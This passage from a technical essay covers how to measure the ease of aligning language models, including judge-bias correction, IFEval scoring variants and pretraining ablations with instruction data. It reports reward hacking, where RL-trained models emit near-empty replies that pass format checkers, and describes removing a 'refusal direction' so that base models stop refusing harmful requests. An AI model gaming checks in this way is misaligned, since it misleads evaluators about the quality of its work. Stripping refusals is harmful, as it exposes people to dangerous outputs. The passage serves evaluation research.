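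Human ratings on a sample of prompts can correct the judge's remaining errors. Let w be the share of prompts on which people would prefer an arm's answer to the reference. Let s be the chance that the judge awards a win when people would, and f the chance that it awards one when people wouldn't. The judge's observed win rate is then

r = s·w + f·(1 − w), which gives w = (r − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a corrected estimate with confidence intervals that include uncertainty in the calibration. The danger in an ablation is that f may differ between the arms. Suppose people like both arms equally and s is 90%, but the judge is more easily impressed by arm B's bad answers because they sound like an assistant's. (The numbers are invented.)

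| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Human win rate, w | 40% | 40% |
| False wins, f | 20% | 35% |
| Judge's win rate, r | 48% | 57% |
| Corrected with the average f | 33% | 47% |
| Corrected with each arm's own f | 40% | 40% |

Correcting both arms with the same error rate widens a false gap of 9 points to 14. The researcher therefore needs separate human ratings for each arm, from people who don't know which arm each answer came from and have time to check the facts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that allows the judge's error rates to vary across groups of outputs, and a researcher could treat the arms as groups. The main drawback is lower precision. If people rate 100 losing answers from each arm, uncertainty in f alone gives the corrected gap a standard error of about 6 points, and halving that error requires 400 answers from each arm.

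## Scores from rules that check format and instructions

A rule-checked score needs no judge model. If a user asks for an answer of under 50 words, a few lines of code can count the words. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it measures only the answer's length.

### How IFEval grades an answer

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the most widely used test of this kind. The team is different from the one behind LIMA. IFEval has 541 prompts, each combining a base request with one to three instructions that a short program can verify. The 25 types of instruction include word limits, required or forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, JSON output, all capitals, no commas, and an exact closing phrase. The team used a language model to remove contradictory prompts and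 reword the rest, then edited the prompts by hand.

In one prompt, the task is to say who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, in "less than 487 words". The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program checks only the word limit, so a wrong answer within the limit would also pass.

Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions that a model follows. Prompt-level accuracy is stricter, because it is the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction. A model that follows each instruction 80% of the time, independently, follows all the instructions in a prompt with three instructions about 51% of the time.

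Checking can also be strict or loose. Strict checking takes the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose checking tries eight versions, made by removing the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, or any combination of these (including none). An instruction i counts as followed if any version passes:

loose(r, i) = 1 if strict(t(r), i) = 1 for at least one of the eight versions t(r).

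Suppose a prompt asks how to store tomatoes, in all lowercase, with at least 20 words, ending with the phrase "keep them dry." A model replies in two lines. The first is "Sure, here is how to store tomatoes:" and the second is "leave them on the counter until they are ripe. then eat them soon. keep them dry." (The prompt and reply are invented.)

| Instruction | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | Fail, because of the S in "Sure" | Pass, with the first line removed |
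| At least 20 words | Pass, with 23 words | Pass, as written |
| Exact closing phrase | Pass | Pass |
| **Instruction-level score** | 2 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 |
| **Prompt-level score** | 0 | 1 |

The loose score is generous here because removing the first line leaves the reply with only 16 words, so no single version meets all three requirements. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose checking can pass answers that break a word limit, and they recommend using it only alongside strict checking.

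The choice among the four scores matters when comparing papers. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 76.9% (prompt-level strict), 79.3% (prompt-level loose), 83.6% (instruction-level strict) and 85.4% (instruction-level loose). Later papers report different scores. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports prompt-level strict accuracy in its main text, *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses instruction-level loose accuracy, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four.

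### An early score for telling base from tuned models

A simpler test is whether the model answers at all. In *Becoming self-instruct*, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) proposed the Instruction Following Score (IFS), the share of a model's responses that look like an answer rather than a continuation of the user's text. A small trained classifier labels the responses instead of a hand-written rule, but it doesn't judge their quality. About half of the 7,340 test inputs are instructions cut off partway, such as "What if". An assistant should ask for the rest, while a base model tends to complete the sentence.

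| Model | All inputs | Complete instructions | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-7B with a short prompt suffix | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 (tuned) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 (base) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

GPT-2, a weak base model from 2019, scored higher than the tuned text-davinci-003. The classifier seems to have learned from responses without their instructions, so it could count a tidy paragraph on the wrong subject as an answer. The paper also lists the untuned LLaMA-13B at 0.81 in one table and 0.31 in another. The 0.81 matches the model's score with the prompt suffix, so it is probably a mistake in the first table.

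AlShikh and colleagues also used the score to decide when to stop tuning. They fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on about 410,000 examples, and the score levelled off at 0.90–0.95 after roughly 8,000. They asked each model 100 questions of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are the better pet, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo classify the answers as subjective or objective. Most of the shift toward objective answers came after the first 8,000 examples. A developer who wants a model to respond like an assistant but otherwise change as little as possible could therefore stop there, though the evidence comes from one dataset and one other trait.

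These numbers are mainly of historical interest, because current assistants nearly always answer. The score could still be useful for an untuned base model if the classifier is also given the instruction.

### Familiar constraints and new ones

IFEval's 25 instruction types have been public since 2023, and developers now train on similar ones. In *VerIF* (2025), reinforcement learning on length, keyword, format, content and style constraints raised scores in most of IFEval's categories. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports a 21.6% gain on IFEval for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after similar training.

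Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether models that follow familiar constraints can also follow new ones. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The requests come from previously unreleased real conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. Many models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, but leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

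Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But the new constraints also look harder, so the gap between the benchmarks could come from difficulty, unfamiliarity or both. Their training experiments give better evidence. In one, they trained a model on the same types of constraint as IFEval but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. It consistently did worse on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range, so it had partly learned to handle particular numbers.

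The same paper describes a model that scored high without being an assistant. It was the Qwen2.5-7B base model, trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only meeting constraints.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Maths (GSM8K) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, ordinary post-training | 82.4% | 28.9% | 87.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, trained only on constraints | 87.8% | 53.7% | 15.3% | 1.1% |

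The second model is better aligned according to both format scores, but almost nobody would want to use it. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute its low scores on other measures to the lack of post-training.

In a pretraining ablation, a model given added instruction data may therefore have trained on IFEval's constraints before any tuning. A researcher can search the added data for IFEval's templates and report results on constraints that don't appear there.

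### The same requirement in other words

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, which leaves little room to separate the strongest models. They corrected some flawed prompts and added nine variants of every prompt. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three slightly change the requirement or the task. A model gets credit only if it passes all ten prompts in a set. Under this scoring, GPT-5's score fell to 78.4%, and the smallest Qwen3 model's fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

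Part of that fall is expected, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten 66% of the time, which is below its actual 78.4%. It passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4% of sets. The change in ranking is more informative, as Gemma 3 27B was 17th of 26 open models on IFEval but 7th when all ten prompts had to pass.

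Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolated the wording itself. They gave models 100 short questions with an exact word count between 5 and 12, and changed only the sentence that stated the count. The program that checked the answers stayed the same. These are the pooled results for nine models:

| How the prompt states the requirement | Answers with exactly N words |
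|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

The wording also changed which model ranked first. Among eleven models, "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. Wording that is unclear to people can't explain such effects. Five annotators all agreed that another wording required exactly N words, yet it lowered the models' score by 12.2 points. In a test of JSON output, however, the "avoid" wording gave the highest score.

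An arm pretrained on instruction data with one standard phrasing might do well on a benchmark because the benchmark uses the same phrasing. To guard against this, a researcher can state each requirement in several ways and report the average score, the lowest score and whether the ranking of the arms changes with the phrasing.

### Bad answers that pass and good ones that fail

The false answer about the ice rink is hypothetical, but models do produce nearly empty answers that pass. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model's answer to the original request received an average rating of 9.33 out of 10 from three judge models. When the request also required the answer to include exactly five numbers, the model's whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which earned full credit on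 IFBench but a quality rating of 2.00.

Training on the checker's result makes this more common. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on verifiable constraints. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points on prompts that it passed both times. Pyatkin and colleagues print an extreme example, in which the response to a maths question about a flower shop's prices only repeats the required keywords in bold.

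The quality ratings probably exaggerate the loss somewhat. The judge rates the reply as an answer to the original request, so a reply that is short because the prompt demanded it may look thin, and judges tend to favour longer answers. But the loss can be avoided. Yoon and colleagues added a small bonus for replies that passed the check and were reasonably likely under the original model given the request alone, and gave no reward to replies that were suspiciously predictable. The IFBench score then rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.59.

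A good answer can also fail a format check. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* points out that when a prompt asks for JSON and the model writes "Sure, here is the answer:" above a correct JSON object, strict checking fails the response and loose checking passes it. In the JSON test by Zhan and colleagues, 79% to 87% of outputs failed because the program could not parse them, and almost none failed for having the wrong fields. Some of the outputs that could not be parsed may have contained the right data with extra text around it.

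A third weakness is that scores for an assistant's style stop rising early. Once two arms both reach an IFS of about 0.93, the score can't show whether one gives better answers. Format errors also levelled off early in the learning curves. The claim that format is easy to learn holds for answering in an assistant's style, but much less for following detailed instructions, such as writing exactly four paragraphs. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, small selected training sets improved knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave the best IFEval scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise needed longer programs for IFEval than for maths.

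### What a base model's score mixes together

Pyatkin and colleagues left the base models out of their results because those models have no chat template. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) does score base models, comparing them with tuned models on IFEval, using greedy decoding and a limit of 1,280 tokens per response.

A base model's score on such a test depends at least on its ability to follow the stated requirement, avoid repeating itself, and stop when the answer is complete. If it writes a correct 40-word reply but then invents the user's next message and continues to the token limit, it fails a 50-word maximum or a required closing phrase. But the extra text lets it pass a 400-word minimum, and may happen to include a required keyword that the reply lacked. Failing to stop can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the mix of instructions. Loose checking doesn't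 solve this problem because it removes only one line from each end of the output.

Repetition has similar effects, because a sentence repeated fifty times meets a minimum length. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes giving zero to any response that repeats itself excessively, is incoherent or uses the wrong language. This stops bad text from earning credit, but it hides the reason for a low score. An arm that loops on 15% of prompts looks the same as one that ignores 15% of the requirements.

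Reporting each part separately is more useful. The researcher counts how many responses end before the token limit and how many contain loops. One simple sign of looping is a low share of distinct pairs among the adjacent token pairs in a response. In one experiment by Yoon and colleagues, this share was 0.71 for the original model and 0.18 for a model that had learned to repeat itself. The researcher then scores every response twice, once as written and once after cutting it off where a new user turn begins, which few-shot tests also require.

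To measure whether the model reads the requirement, the researcher can run the same checks on responses to prompts that leave it out. Plenty of answers have fewer than 487 words without being told to, and even the Olmo model with random weights passed some of IFEval's checks. The useful quantity is

lift = (pass rate when the prompt states the requirement) − (pass rate when it doesn't).

Here are invented results for two arms, with strict prompt-level scores:

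| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that stop on their own | 40% | 95% |
| Responses with loops | 15% | 3% |
| Score as written | 22% | 41% |
| Score after cutting at a new user turn | 37% | 42% |
| Same checks, requirement left out of the prompt | 20% | 21% |
| Lift | 17 points | 21 points |

Arm B leads by 19 points when responses are scored as written but by only 5 after they are cut, so most of its lead comes from stopping at the right point. This is a real advantage, but a developer could get much of it with a stop rule. With 541 prompts, each score near 40% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the remaining 5-point gap would need a paired test before it could support a conclusion.

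### Checking the answer as well as the format

The simplest protection against empty and false answers is to give each prompt a checkable requirement and a question with a known answer, and to grade both. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* describes a benchmark that does this, MathIF, which attaches verifiable instructions to maths problems and scores both compliance with the instructions and the final answer.

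Both scores should come from the same responses, and the researcher should report how often a response passes both checks. Two separate averages don't determine this number. If 70% of responses meet the requirement and 60% are correct, the share that do both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Here is an invented case:

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirement | 70% | 70% |
| Correct answer | 60% | 60% |
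| Both | 55% | 35% |

Each score is the same for both arms, but arm A gives a usable answer far more often. In arm B, meeting one goal seems to make meeting the other less likely. Asking the same questions without the requirement would test this. If arm B's accuracy then rises from 60% to 75% and arm A's hardly changes, following the instruction is lowering arm B's accuracy.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a judge or human raters must still score the content. The raters should see the full prompt so that they don't mark down a 20-word answer for being short when the user asked for 20 words.

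## Pretraining experiments that add or remove instruction and chat data

Many developers now deliberately add assistant-style data to pretraining. The Olmo 3 team did, and *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano as another example. Comparing released models can't show how much this data matters, because the models differ in size, architecture, pretraining text and tuning all at once. A dispute about refusals illustrates the problem.

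### Refusals before any tuning

*Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models can refuse harmful requests without tuning. It tested three base models and their tuned versions on 100 harmful instructions, counting a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the tuned models 90%, while both groups refused about 3% of harmless ones. The 48% is a rough figure because phrase matching misses refusals worded differently and small changes to a prompt can change how a base model responds. The post acknowledges that Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma.

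To look for the cause inside the models, the researchers also averaged a model's internal activations on 32 harmful instructions and on 32 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing it almost stopped them refusing, and a direction taken from the tuned model also worked in the base model. Tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had.

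The two models could have learned to refuse in at least three ways. Both came out after ChatGPT, so its refusals may have leaked into their web text. Filtering may also have helped, since Google says it filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe utterances, and a corpus with fewer harmful answers has relatively more refusals. Finally, the developers may have deliberately added instruction data. Commenters on the post point out that the Qwen2 report describes pretraining on instruction data and on text written by earlier Qwen models, and they suspect the same of Qwen 1.5. The Qwen base model also had no trouble with Qwen's chat template, whereas the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's.

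LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predate ChatGPT, so ChatGPT transcripts aren't necessary for refusals. But its refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, its tuned version, were long and moralising. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop the LLaMA base model from refusing, and adding it often made it respond that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Leaked ChatGPT transcripts might explain why the newer base models refuse more like chatbots, but according to the post, the difference could also be because LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction.

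Another test in the comments used Pythia 12B, an older model whose training corpus is public. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only "User" and "Assistant" labels, and all of them when the prompt included Vicuna's opening sentences, which describe a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of the refusals with Vicuna's sentences were again claims of incompetence. One commenter suggests that assistants in ordinary text often decline harmful instructions, and another adds that a base model would expect fewer scruples from a "henchman". This explanation doesn't require any chatbot text in the training data, and it fits the Pythia result well. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require pretraining models that differ in only one of them.

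### Seven per cent instruction data

*Index SLM Technical Report*, from the Chinese video company Bilibili, describes a small language model with 1.9 billion non-embedding parameters. Its ablation compares two 50,000-step branches of one pretraining run, only one of which included instruction data. In both branches, the learning rate falls and the natural text includes extra books, papers and encyclopedias.

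| Test | Examples in the prompt | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 5 | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 5 | 42.35 | 49.79 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 5 | 43.61 | 52.41 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0 | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 0 | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0 | 63.21 | 57.80 |
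| GSM8K (maths word problems) | Not stated | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Not stated | 12.20 | 18.29 |

The team calls this inflation of benchmark scores and notes that it is large enough to reorder public leaderboards. Inflation seems a fair description of at least part of the gain. Exam scores rose by 7 to 9 points with five examples in the prompt, while science scores rose by 17 points with none. If instruction data mainly taught the model how to handle a test question, it would probably help less when the prompt already contains examples. The tests also differ in subject, so the comparison is only weak evidence. The model had to write out its own answers to the maths problems, and its improvement there may reflect practice on similar problems.

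HellaSwag is the test closest to ordinary text continuation, and the only one where the added data lowered the score. But the team also released a pair of models trained for longer, and there the HellaSwag score rose from 62.63 for Index-1.9B-Pure, which had no instruction data, to 80.69 for Index-1.9B, which did. The team doesn't explain the reversal, but the scoring method may have contributed. For these tests, the team computes one score from the probability of each option's text and another from the probability of its letter, then reports the higher. A model that has learned to answer with letters could gain a lot from the second score.

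The 7% share of instruction data is also large in absolute terms. If the branches used the main run's batch size of 4 million tokens, each was trained on about 200 billion tokens, including about 14 billion tokens of instruction data, which is nearly 19,000 times the size of LIMA's training set.

These scores measure an untuned model's knowledge or its ability to select an answer, not how easy either branch would be to align. The only chat model in the report comes from the branch with instruction data, so the report doesn't show whether fine-tuning would quickly close the gap between the two.

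### Pretraining on nothing but instructions and answers

*FineInstructions* includes an arm pretrained only on instructions and answers, far more than a 7% share. The researchers started with about 18 million real queries from sources such as forums, search engines and chat logs, and turned them into templates with blanks. For each pretraining document, they retrieved templates that fitted it, and a small model filled in the blanks and picked an answer out of the document. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied text. Another model then graded every pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored 4 or 5.

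They pretrained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on the same number of tokens, with the same tokenizer. The comparison arms used the original documents, or versions of those documents from other rewriting methods. These are the results on a corpus of about 300 billion tokens:

| Pretraining text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | Comparisons won by the FineInstructions model |
|---|---|---|---|
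| Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Documents rephrased by a model | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Model-written questions and answers | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| FineInstructions pairs | 33.0% | 3.9 | — |

The last column uses length-corrected AlpacaEval. The model pretrained on ordinary documents did better against the FineInstructions model than the one pretrained on simpler questions and answers did, so a question-and-answer format alone doesn't produce a better assistant. *FineInstructions* attributes its model's advantage to the variety of requests in its data, which is plausible because the other datasets concentrate on academic question types.

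MixEval combines questions from existing tests, and restructured text improved accuracy on some of them much more than others. Accuracy rose from 28.0% to 45.2% on the MMLU questions and from 13.6% to 38.0% on DROP, which asks about a passage in the prompt. On TriviaQA, which mostly requires recalling facts, it rose only from 20.4% to 20.9%, so the model pretrained on documents had learned about as many trivia facts as the one pretrained on restructured text. Its 28.0% on MMLU is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it may not have known how to use what it had learned to answer exam questions. With the smaller 23-billion-token corpus, TriviaQA accuracy rose from 3.2% to 13.2%, so restructured text may help a model absorb facts when it has less text to learn from.

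All three benchmarks rely on judge models, and a judge model also filtered the pretraining pairs. Without the filter, the FineInstructions model won only 54.9% of comparisons with the model pretrained on documents, and its MixEval score hardly changed (33.3%). The filter therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the model's margin above 50%. It may have selected better answers, or just the kind that judge models score highly. On the smaller corpus, the filter raised the win rate only from 72.1% to 73.6%.

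The FineInstructions model's lead also shrank as the models got larger. It won 65.1% of comparisons at 300 million parameters, 63.6% at 1.8 billion and 59.0% at 7 billion. At 7 billion, it scored 4.3 on MT-Bench-101, compared with 4.4 for the model pretrained on documents, but it still led by nearly 10 points on MixEval.

*FineInstructions* deliberately leaves out perplexity and acknowledges that ordinary pretraining would probably do better on it. It also says that its models give short answers a low probability, which makes tests based on option probabilities unsuitable. The Index team used that kind of test. If *FineInstructions* had done the same, it might have reported that instruction data makes a model worse.

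The researchers tested these models without tuning them first, and the prompt contained only the headings "Instruction" and "Answer". The results therefore compare the arms with almost no adaptation. A URIAL prompt or a hundred fine-tuning examples might remove much of the difference, especially since the researchers read the answers and found few broken ones from any arm.

### Can more fine-tuning catch up?

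If assistant-style data in pretraining only reduces the fine-tuning a model needs, a model pretrained without it should catch up when given more fine-tuning. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this for reasoning data, which consisted of questions with worked answers. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline had no reasoning data. In the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the mixture. One used a large, varied set, another used a small set of carefully chosen long solutions, and the third used both.

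The researchers then gave the models SFT on the small set of long solutions, and gave the baseline twice as much.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average | Maths | Science | Code | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary SFT | 29.92 | 42.79 | 35.83 | 10.48 | 30.59 |
| None, double SFT | 34.01 | 48.05 | 40.69 | 14.60 | 32.70 |
| Small set | 37.33 | 50.52 | 40.00 | 24.76 | 34.06 |
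| Large, varied set | 46.70 | 60.79 | 50.67 | 28.57 | 46.79 |
| Both sets | 50.95 | 64.67 | 53.74 | 35.55 | 49.82 |

(Akter and colleagues set the doubled run against a baseline of 26.62, which seems to average several SFT datasets. The 29.92 in the first row is for the same SFT data as the rest.)

They conclude that SFT can't compensate for a weak foundation. This looks right for the two models with the varied set, since the baseline was still 13 to 17 points behind them after double SFT. The comparison with the small set is much closer. With double SFT, the baseline was slightly ahead in science and within 2.5 points in maths and instruction following. About three quarters of the remaining gap comes from code, which has a single benchmark.

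One doubling also covers only a very short part of the learning curve. It added about 4 points, so another might have closed the 3.3-point gap to the small-set model. If each doubling kept adding 4 points, the baseline would have needed about four more to reach the best model, or 32 times the original SFT data. Using that much data could be impractical, but that wouldn't show that SFT can never close the gap. The early-data models had also trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning text before SFT began, so doubling the baseline's SFT data doesn't make the arms equal in total reasoning data.

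The two models pretrained with the varied set had almost the same average before tuning, 64.09 without the small set and 64.07 with it. After SFT, the model with the small set was 4.25 points ahead, a difference that a comparison of only the base models would have missed. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect of high-quality data that tuning brings out. But the SFT examples came from the small set, which was already in that model's pretraining data, so some of the advantage may come from repetition.

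The gap remained after reinforcement learning, with averages of 37.92 for the baseline and 56.66 for the model with both sets. Some of this gap may come from how the baseline responds to tuning rather than from its knowledge. Its average on MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, fell from 47 before tuning to 39 afterwards, while the other model's rose from 54 to 65. The tests before and after tuning used different procedures, but a model is unlikely to lose that much knowledge. The baseline may have had trouble finishing or formatting its long answers.

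Changing the SFT data also moved maths and IFEval scores in opposite directions. Averaged over the three early-data models, SFT on the small set gave 58.66 in maths and 43.56 on IFEval, while SFT on the varied set gave 32.28 in maths and 54.61 on IFEval. An ablation that fine-tunes all its models on one dataset can therefore give a result that holds only for that dataset.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) similarly argues that, for specialised subjects, developers who rely on fine-tuning alone need a larger model to match one that saw the subject's data in pretraining, and that the smaller model is cheaper once it has answered enough queries. Both studies concern knowledge and reasoning. An assistant's style is probably much easier to add late, since format errors level off early in learning curves.

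### A model trained on text from before 1931

The opposite experiment removes assistant-style data. Filtering a modern corpus thoroughly is difficult, but text from before 1931 contains no chatbot conversations. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of such text in English, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

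For the first round of SFT, they made prompts and responses from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They avoided ready-made instruction sets because these would have taught the model modern facts and modern ideas of an assistant. They then did preference training on new prompts, such as requests to summarise a document or continue a conversation, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing between talkie's answers. During this stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions on held-out prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of SFT used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

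So a model with almost no modern text in its pretraining can become a conversation partner. This is better evidence than LLaMA 1, whose corpus included decades of online questions and answers. It doesn't prove that a base model needs no assistant-style data in the broad sense, because the 1930 corpus presumably includes many cookbooks and etiquette manuals, which also contain instructions.

It is weaker evidence of how easy talkie was to align. The rating of 2.0 suggests that SFT on the old manuals left talkie fairly poor at following instructions, though cookbooks and dictionaries contain few examples of summarising or of conversations with several turns. The improvement came from training with a modern model as the judge, and the same model gave the score. A smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training, so the training clearly made its style more modern as well. Levine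 and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to use their own historical models as judges later.

The corpus also contains some later text, even though the researchers used a classifier to filter out anachronistic documents. The smaller version learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. This information probably came from misdated documents or from introductions and footnotes added later. A few such pages are unlikely to have taught the model to act as an assistant, but they show how hard it is to remove one kind of text completely.

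A score of 3.4 would mean more beside the score of a comparable model. Levine and colleagues trained one, a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages. When they compared the two as base models, the modern one did better on average, though the two were similar in language understanding and numeracy. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. The announcement doesn't include a comparison after identical tuning, which would be more relevant to ease of alignment.

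Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. The old text came from scanned pages, and in the team's tests a model trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The corpora also differ in subject matter, and only the modern one contains computer code. If the modern twin needed fewer examples to become an assistant, any of these differences could be the reason. A fair test would tune both models on both old and modern examples, because prompts from an 1859 etiquette manual would be closer to talkie's training text and modern prompts would be closer to its twin's.

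### Matching everything except the data

The arms should first be matched on number of tokens. If the totals are equal, instruction data displace some of arm B's natural text, as they presumably did in the Index ablation. If the instruction data are added on top instead, arm B trains for longer. A third arm would help, with the same facts and worked solutions as the instruction data, rewritten as ordinary prose without requests or replies. If arm B beats this arm as well, the difference came from the form of the text rather than its content. The rephrased documents in *FineInstructions* are close to such a control for documents, and they did no better than the originals in its head-to-head test.

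An ablation with three or four shares of instruction data would be more useful than one with two arms, because a single share doesn't show how results change as the share varies. Huang and colleagues studied a similar trade-off in a toy transformer that had to follow chains of steps among 64 entities. Training on a mixture of single facts and worked chains worked better than training on either alone. The best proportion depended on how long the chains were and how many of the facts they covered, and there is no reason to expect one right share of instruction data either.

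All arms also need the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If a researcher built a separate tokenizer from each arm's corpus, a phrase common in assistant text, such as "Here are some", might take fewer tokens in arm B. Equal token counts would then no longer mean equal amounts of text, and token-level losses and shifts would not be comparable across arms.

The tuning also has to match across arms, with an equal search for the learning rate in each, as for any learning curve. The tuning examples shouldn't also appear in one arm's pretraining data, because that would cause the same problem as with the latent effect in *Front-Loading Reasoning*.

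### How much two identical runs differ

Researchers most often skip repeated runs, because pretraining is expensive. jkminder's *nanochat-d26 ClimbMix base model (973M)* documents a pair of small models that shows why repeated runs matter. The study inserted artificial correlations into one model's pretraining data and left the other's unchanged. It didn't test assistant data, but the two models were matched unusually carefully. Both used the same tokenizer, trained once and never changed, and the same frozen snapshot of the corpus. The untreated model trained on a fixed budget of 7.35 billion tokens.

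The untreated model scored 0.2485 on CORE, an average over 22 tasks, and the treated model scored 0.2471. The model card includes a warning against treating this difference as an effect, which is sensible because the difference is 0.0014 and the spread between runs is about 0.0165.

The card doesn't explain how it measured the spread. If 0.0165 is the standard deviation of a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0165, or about 0.023. A researcher with one run per arm would then need a gap of about 0.046 for significance at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, the number of runs in each arm is roughly

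n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d².

With σ = 0.0165 and d = 0.0014, that is about 2,200 runs per arm. With d = 0.03 it is about five.

Tuning the same base model several times doesn't solve this. If results vary by σ_p between pretraining runs and by σ_t between tuning runs, then with R pretraining runs and K tunings of each, the standard error of an arm's average score is

SE = √( σ_p² / R + σ_t² / (R K) ).

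Suppose σ_p is 2 points and σ_t is 3. One pretraining run tuned a hundred times has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 1.8 for four pretraining runs tuned once each.

Branching both arms from one checkpoint also reduces the noise and takes less compute, because the arms share all earlier training. In the Index report, the model's MMLU score jumped from about 26 to 33 between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, with no change in the data mixture, and the team can't explain why. If only one of two separate runs had made this jump when they were compared, the result would have been a 7-point gap, about the size of the effect of the instruction data. Both of the report's branches began after the jump, so it can't explain that effect. However, branching only tests data added late in pretraining.

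Among these ablations, only the toy experiments by Huang and colleagues, which used three seeds, report repeated pretraining runs. The largest effects, such as the 17-point gains on science questions, are probably too big to be noise. The 0.1-point difference between the 7-billion-parameter models on MT-Bench-101 is small enough to be noise, and the 3.3-point gap to the small-set model in *Front-Loading Reasoning* may be too.

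### Which measures these studies used

The table sets the four main experiments against the five measures of how easy a model is to align.

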